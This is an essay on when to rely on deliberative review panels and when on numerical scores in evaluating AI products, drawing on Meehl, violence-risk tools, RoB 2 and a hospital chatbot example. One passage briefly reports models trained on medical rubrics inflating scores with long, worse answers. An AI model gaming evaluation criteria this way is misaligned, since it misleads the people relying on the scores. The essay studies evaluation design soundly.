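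Inside a company, people can use a number to get resources that they couldn't get with an argument. One product manager in the checklist study said it was hard to justify work on fairness because it didn't improve any of the figures the company used to judge the team. Another wanted a vice-president to see a quarterly list of managers rated green, yellow or red on fairness, so that the vice-president could ask about the red ratings and offer help. The humanities staff in Nguyen's example similarly needed targets so that they could put specific demands to the university's management and different representatives could track progress over the years.

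Published scores also give outsiders that leverage. The United Nations ranks countries on human development, and Nguyen says governments became eager to rise in the ranking although it carried no reward. He presents this as value capture, since the governments largely ignored the accompanying report on how much the ranking simplified. But a campaigner for better schools might welcome even a crude number that embarrasses a government. Parents choosing a chatbot for their child can't attend the developer's review meetings, but they can compare published scores.

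A published review can also give outsiders leverage, as the written analysis of Canada's work permit tool did for immigration lawyers. But the lawyers had to find it, read it and understand what it meant for their clients, and few applicants could have done that themselves.

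## When to keep a deliberative rubric and when to use a number

The case for replacing discussion with a formula is strongest where people can later check who was right. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) describes the clinical method as informal human judgment, sometimes with discussion at a case conference, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. By that definition a review panel uses the clinical method, so Meehl's findings are relevant to panels as well as individual experts.

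### Seventy years of formulas against experts

Meehl was interested in questions such as whether an applicant would do well at law school, a prisoner would reoffend on parole, or a depressed patient would attempt suicide. The earliest comparison he found was from 1928. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

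Burgess also compared his count with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

| Who made the prediction | Correct about men expected to keep parole | Correct about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count, with a cut-off of ten factors | 86% | 51% |

The margins are small in places, but the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" about difficult cases, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

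In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgment in predicting health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 46% of the studies, and clinicians in 6%. In the other 48%, the most common result, the two did about equally well. In a later analysis of 48 predictions, which Recht also cites, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%. When the two do about equally well, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less.

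Burgess's formula was a checklist with one point per item, much like a benchmark that sums its criteria, but he could check his total against what the men did after their release. Physicians who give a criterion seven points are judging its importance, and nobody has checked whether patients recover better when an answer earns those points. Recht calls any fixed procedure a mechanical rule, and calls a mechanical rule actuarial if it is derived from how often something happened in the past. Most rubric scores in AI evaluation are mechanical but not actuarial. They apply the same rule to every case, as Burgess's count did, but lack the record of outcomes that made his count trustworthy.

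### Why averages favour the formula

Recht thinks statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 patients leave hospital with identical records, and 30 of them later return with complications. Someone who has only the records must give all 100 the same probability, *p*, of returning. If the error for each patient is the squared difference between *p* and what happened (1 for returning, 0 for not), then:

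average error = 0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

The error is smallest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the rate for the group. A doctor who gives every patient a 50% chance has an average error of 0.25. To do better than 0.21, a doctor has to know something that isn't in the records.

Doctors often notice relevant facts that a statistical table leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. Anyone who sees the leg will predict a night at home, while a table of past Fridays still gives 90%. Meehl accepted that experts notice such facts, but he proposed recording each time an expert claims to have noticed one and counting how often the expert is right.

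The derivation shows what the best possible rule would be, but it doesn't show that a real formula comes close to it. If only four earlier patients had the same record, their outcomes are a poor guide to the fifth patient's. Populations also change, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they become inaccurate within years. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a small set of possible outcomes and considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. The question "What could go wrong if people recovering alone rely on this chatbot?" has no fixed set of answers, so we can't calculate a success rate for it.

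### A guided judgment against a calculated score

Psychiatrists who assess the risk of violence have both deliberative rubrics and numerical tools, and researchers have compared the two for decades. The HCR-20 is a deliberative rubric. According to *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, it has 20 risk factors in three domains: a person's history, their current clinical state and the management of future risk. Gunenc (2025) explains that the assessor rates each factor 0, 1 or 2 and then makes a final judgment of the risk. No formula determines this judgment, which is usually low, moderate or high. The HCR-20's main rival, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), is actuarial. An assessor scores 12 items, and the total places the person in one of nine risk groups.

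Researchers usually report accuracy as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.69 for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20.

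That apparent draw between judgment and calculation may not reflect a test of judgment at all. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR 20* reviewed 191 studies of the second version and found that 92% relied on the sum of the item scores, even though the tool is meant to guide judgment.

Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, compared total scores with assessors' final judgments, which most studies had not done. Across 69 samples, covering 10,871 people and several tools of the same type as the HCR-20, the totals had an AUC of 0.698 and the judgments 0.701. The difference was significant in only eight samples. But in the 23 samples where Chevalier could analyse both together, people whom assessors put one risk level higher than others with the same total had about twice the odds of the outcome. A service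 that records both would therefore probably predict better than one that records either alone.

Guy (2008), in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, found no clear winner between actuarial tools and structured judgment in 44 samples that compared them directly. This counts against the claim, made by supporters of actuarial tools, that structured judgment is inferior in all circumstances. Still, calculation does better in some settings. In research on sexual violence that Chevalier cites, an actuarial approach and the summed items of a judgment tool had almost the same effect size (0.67 and 0.66), while the assessors' final judgments had an effect size of 0.46. Burghart (2025), in *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, found that actuarial tools also did better when police used them, and that tools performed notably better in studies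 led by their own developers.

The strongest evidence against expert discretion comes from overrides, in which an assessor changes the risk level that an actuarial tool has produced. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) reports that, among offenders whose levels were changed, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the change to 0.593 after it. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) likewise found no improvement when officers in the US federal supervision system departed from the tool. Meehl asked for this kind of comparison, and most of these assessors apparently had no equivalent of his broken leg, a decisive fact that the tool had missed. Some may have raised a person's level because an earlier offence was serious, which may justify caution without making another offence more likely. HCR-20 assessors weigh all 20 factors before they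 reach a judgment, which may be why their judgments did no worse than the total scores.

Both sides are arguing about modest differences in weak data. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of their 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. In 47, the outcome was a new offence or recidivism, so violence that never reached the authorities mostly didn't count. Treatment also changes the outcome, so if a clinician rates a patient as high risk and the hospital then prevents the violence, the rating looks like a mistake. Chevalier found lower accuracy in field studies (AUC about 0.65) than in research studies (about 0.71), and *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* could not validate the items or totals of the newest HCR-20 on British patients.

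Even a tool with an AUC of 0.7 makes many errors. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples and found no evidence that actuarial and judgment-based tools differed in accuracy. In the typical sample, 91% of the people whom violence tools rated as low risk stayed non-violent, but only 41% of those rated moderate or high risk became violent. A hospital that detained everyone rated moderate or high risk would therefore detain more people who would not have become violent than people who would.

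Having some structure clearly helps. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues warned that older reviews favouring structured tools depended on poor studies, two thirds of them from the 1980s or earlier. But Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) analysed 31 studies with 45,673 judgments and found that the tools still outperformed unstructured judgment. There is therefore least reason to trust predictions from a panel without a rubric.

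### RoB 2, where a rule proposes and a person decides

Some methods combine a rule with a discussion. Cochrane moved away from point scores after the 25 quality scales Jüni compared gave conflicting results on the same trials. In 2019, its researchers released RoB 2, a tool for judging the risk of bias in a trial's result. It covers five sources of bias: assignment of patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results.

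For each source, the assessor answers a short series of signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Suppose patients in a trial rated their own pain, and the method of measurement was suitable and the same for both groups. The assessor then works through these steps:

1. Did the people who assessed the outcome know which treatment the patient had received? If not, the proposed rating is low risk.
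2. If they did know, could that have influenced the assessment? If not, the rating is still low.
3. If it could have, is it likely that it did? "No" leads to "some concerns" and "yes" to high risk.

RoB 2, a tool for rating the risk of bias in clinical trials, asks whether the people assessing an outcome knew which treatment each patient received and, if so, whether knowing could have influenced their assessment. In an unblinded surgery trial where patients rate their own pain, those who know they had an operation rather than a placebo may well report less pain, so the trial probably gets a high risk rating. If the outcome were death, knowing the treatment would not affect the assessment, and the risk rating would be low. A checklist with the single item "Was the assessment blinded?" would have marked both trials down. RoB 2 keeps some of the context that a flat list loses because it asks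 each question only where the previous answer makes it relevant.

The assessor can reject the proposed rating but has to write down why. The overall rating is normally as bad as the worst of the five individual ratings, so complete data can't offset biased measurement. Several ratings of "some concerns" can also lead to an overall rating of high risk if the assessor thinks they together substantially reduce confidence in the result.

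PROBAST, a related tool for studies of prediction models, shows how a strict veto can stop being informative. As Ogonah and colleagues applied it, a "no" to any signalling question made its domain high risk, and one high-risk domain made the whole study high risk. Nearly every study failed, mainly because only one had checked whether the predicted probabilities matched the actual rates. That is a real weakness in the field, but the overall rating doesn't help a reader find the better studies.

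RoB 2's written reasons haven't made assessors agree. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials* (Minozzi et al., 2020), four people applied the tool to 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall rating had a kappa of 0.16, little better than chance, and each assessment took 28 minutes on average. The same group later found that agreement improved once assessors had written shared instructions for the particular review. The answers still show where a disagreement starts. If two assessors rate the pain outcome differently, they can see that their answers first differed on the third question and discuss that question.

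Automating RoB 2 runs into the same difficulty. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger et al., 2025) compared Claude 2's ratings of 100 trials with those in published Cochrane reviews. The overall ratings matched 41% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. Claude 2 dates from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current models. But a better model would still be scored against ratings that another team of reviewers might not have given. A safer use is to have the model find the passage that answers each signalling question and leave the rating to a person, who can check the passage in seconds.

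### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a method for decisions that no formula can settle, such as whether to buy a company. They call it the mediating assessments protocol. Its main purpose is to stop an early impression from colouring everything that follows. If the calendar company used it to decide whether to release a new version of its assistant, the process would go roughly like this:

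1. Before anyone studies the evidence, the group lists the few aspects that matter, such as accuracy, interruptions, privacy and cost.
2. Different people assess each aspect without knowing what the others have concluded. They compare the product with similar cases, so a finding might be "more interruptions than four of our last five releases".
3. At the meeting, the group takes one aspect at a time. In the version that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in their book *Noise* (2021), each member first writes down a rating alone, then they discuss their differences, then each rates again.
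4. Only when every aspect has its ratings does the group discuss the decision as a whole. Members can use their intuition at this point, and no formula binds them.

If reviewers write down their ratings before the discussion, a junior engineer doesn't have to contradict a vice-president who has already spoken. The ratings also record who disagreed beforehand, which would otherwise be lost once the group reached a consensus.

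The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. Kahneman had them rate six traits separately, and when they complained about being turned into robots, he let them add an intuitive overall score at the end. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the sum of the six ratings predicted recruits' performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the intuitive score, to his surprise, did just as well as the sum. Chevalier's comparison of totals and final judgments had the same result six decades later, and in both cases the intuitive judgment came after a structured look at the parts.

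There is less evidence for the protocol as a whole. Most of it comes from research on hiring interviews, where employers can later see how the people they hired perform. It is harder to tell whether the protocol improves decisions about acquisitions or product launches, because a company makes few of them and never sees what would have happened otherwise.

### What should decide the choice

The choice between a deliberative rubric and a number depends most on whether anyone can check the outcome. If a hospital will know within a month which patients were readmitted, it can fit a formula to past cases, test it on new ones and test experts' exceptions the same way. If nobody will ever observe the outcome, a total score only reflects the opinions of the people who set the point values. It may still be useful for comparing two versions of a product, but it has no more authority than a panel that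 disagrees with it.

Scoring with a number also requires that someone can list the possible faults in advance, which depends as much on what that person knows as on the subject. In the planted-error test, the criteria missed most wrong doses because physicians couldn't predict which drugs an answer would mention. A pharmacist who has the patient's prescription knows the right dose, so they could list a wrong dose as a fault in advance.

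When a single failure should be enough to reject a product, a veto works better than an average, provided that a person confirms each failure. It helps to estimate beforehand how many products would fail, because a veto that stops almost all of them, as PROBAST's did, forces people to either reject nearly everything or ignore the rule.

The choice also depends on whether the people being assessed can raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A prisoner can't change his age at his first offence, so he can't game that item, but he and his therapist can't work on it either. An AI developer can change almost anything about a model's answers, and models trained on medical rubrics learned to write long answers that got higher scores but were worse to read. The more easily a supplier can train a model to meet the criteria, the more a buyer needs hidden test cases, direct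 inspection and a few readers who don't use the rubric.

Reviewers often have to compromise because there are too many cases to discuss. Five people can discuss 40 conversations in an afternoon but not 40,000, and a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations will probably not appear in those 40. For a one-time decision, though, writing and validating a scoring system may take longer than the discussion it replaces.

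### Reviewing a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants to give surgical patients a chatbot, supplied by an outside company, that answers their questions after they go home. The hospital's reviewers have six questions about it, and these conditions suggest using different assessors for different questions.

| Question | Who or what assesses it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the doses it gives match the patient's prescription? | Software | The right answer is on file, and one error is serious |
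| Which patients also need a call from a nurse? | Software, using a formula | The hospital can check who came back |
| Do its answers about wound care contain the necessary facts? | Model grader | Nurses can list the facts, and there are many answers |
| Does it send patients with warning signs to urgent care? | Model grader, with doctors confirming failures | Failures are rare and serious |
| Does it respond well to a worried patient who gives few details? | Panel | Experts disagree, and the reasons matter |
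| Should the hospital launch it, and who answers for its mistakes? | Panel | It is a single decision about responsibility |

The hospital can require the chatbot to display each dose in a fixed format. Software then compares the dose with the prescription, and any mismatch goes to a pharmacist. A model grader would be worse for this check because it might accept a plausible but wrong dose.

Deciding which patients nurses should call is the kind of problem Meehl studied. The hospital has years of records showing which patients returned with complications, so it can calculate a rate for each type of patient and call those above, say, 20%. Nurses will sometimes know a fact that the formula leaves out, like Meehl's broken leg, and want to change the list. Given the evidence on overrides, the hospital could let them add patients but not remove any, because an unnecessary call takes only ten minutes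 and missing a necessary one could do far more harm. It should also record what nurses find on the added calls. If they find problems as often as on the other calls, they are noticing something that the formula leaves out.

For wound care, nurses can turn the hospital's leaflet into criteria, such as whether an answer tells patients to keep the dressing dry for two days. The supplier could raise its score by pasting the whole leaflet into every answer, so the hospital should report answer length alongside the score and have a few patients read some of the answers.

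Testing how a chatbot responds to warning signs takes many cases. If it wrongly reassures one in 1,000 patients who describe such signs, a panel that reads 300 test conversations has only a 26% chance of seeing it happen. With 3,000 conversations the chance is 95%, but at three minutes each they would take 150 hours to read. A model grader that catches 80% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would flag about 62 of the 3,000, including two or three dangerous ones, and doctors could read all 62 in about three hours. The hospital can't assume the grader will catch 80%, but it can estimate the rate by having doctors write 100 dangerous replies, mixing them into the test set and counting how many the grader flags.

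The worried patient who writes, "My stomach feels wrong, is that normal?" is a case for discussion. A surgeon on the panel might want the chatbot to ask about fever straight away. A discharge nurse might object that this patient lives alone and needs to hear first that someone will answer the phone tonight. If the panel members rate 40 such conversations separately before they talk, they will see which ones they disagree on. Sometimes they will agree on a rule that applies widely, for example that the chatbot should always ask whether anyone is at home. That rule can become a criterion that the model grader checks in thousands of conversations.

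For the launch decision, the panel should see each result under its own name, such as "two wrong doses in 5,000 replies", with no overall score. As in RoB 2, a rule can supply a proposed verdict that people can reject in writing. The rule might be that any confirmed wrong dose means no launch. Suppose the pharmacist finds that both mismatches happened because a doctor had changed the prescription that morning and the chatbot had the old version. The panel might decide that the chatbot had copied correctly and that the launch can go ahead. A member who had written down a low safety rating before the meeting could reply that the patient would still have taken the wrong dose, and ask who is responsible for keeping the prescriptions up to date.
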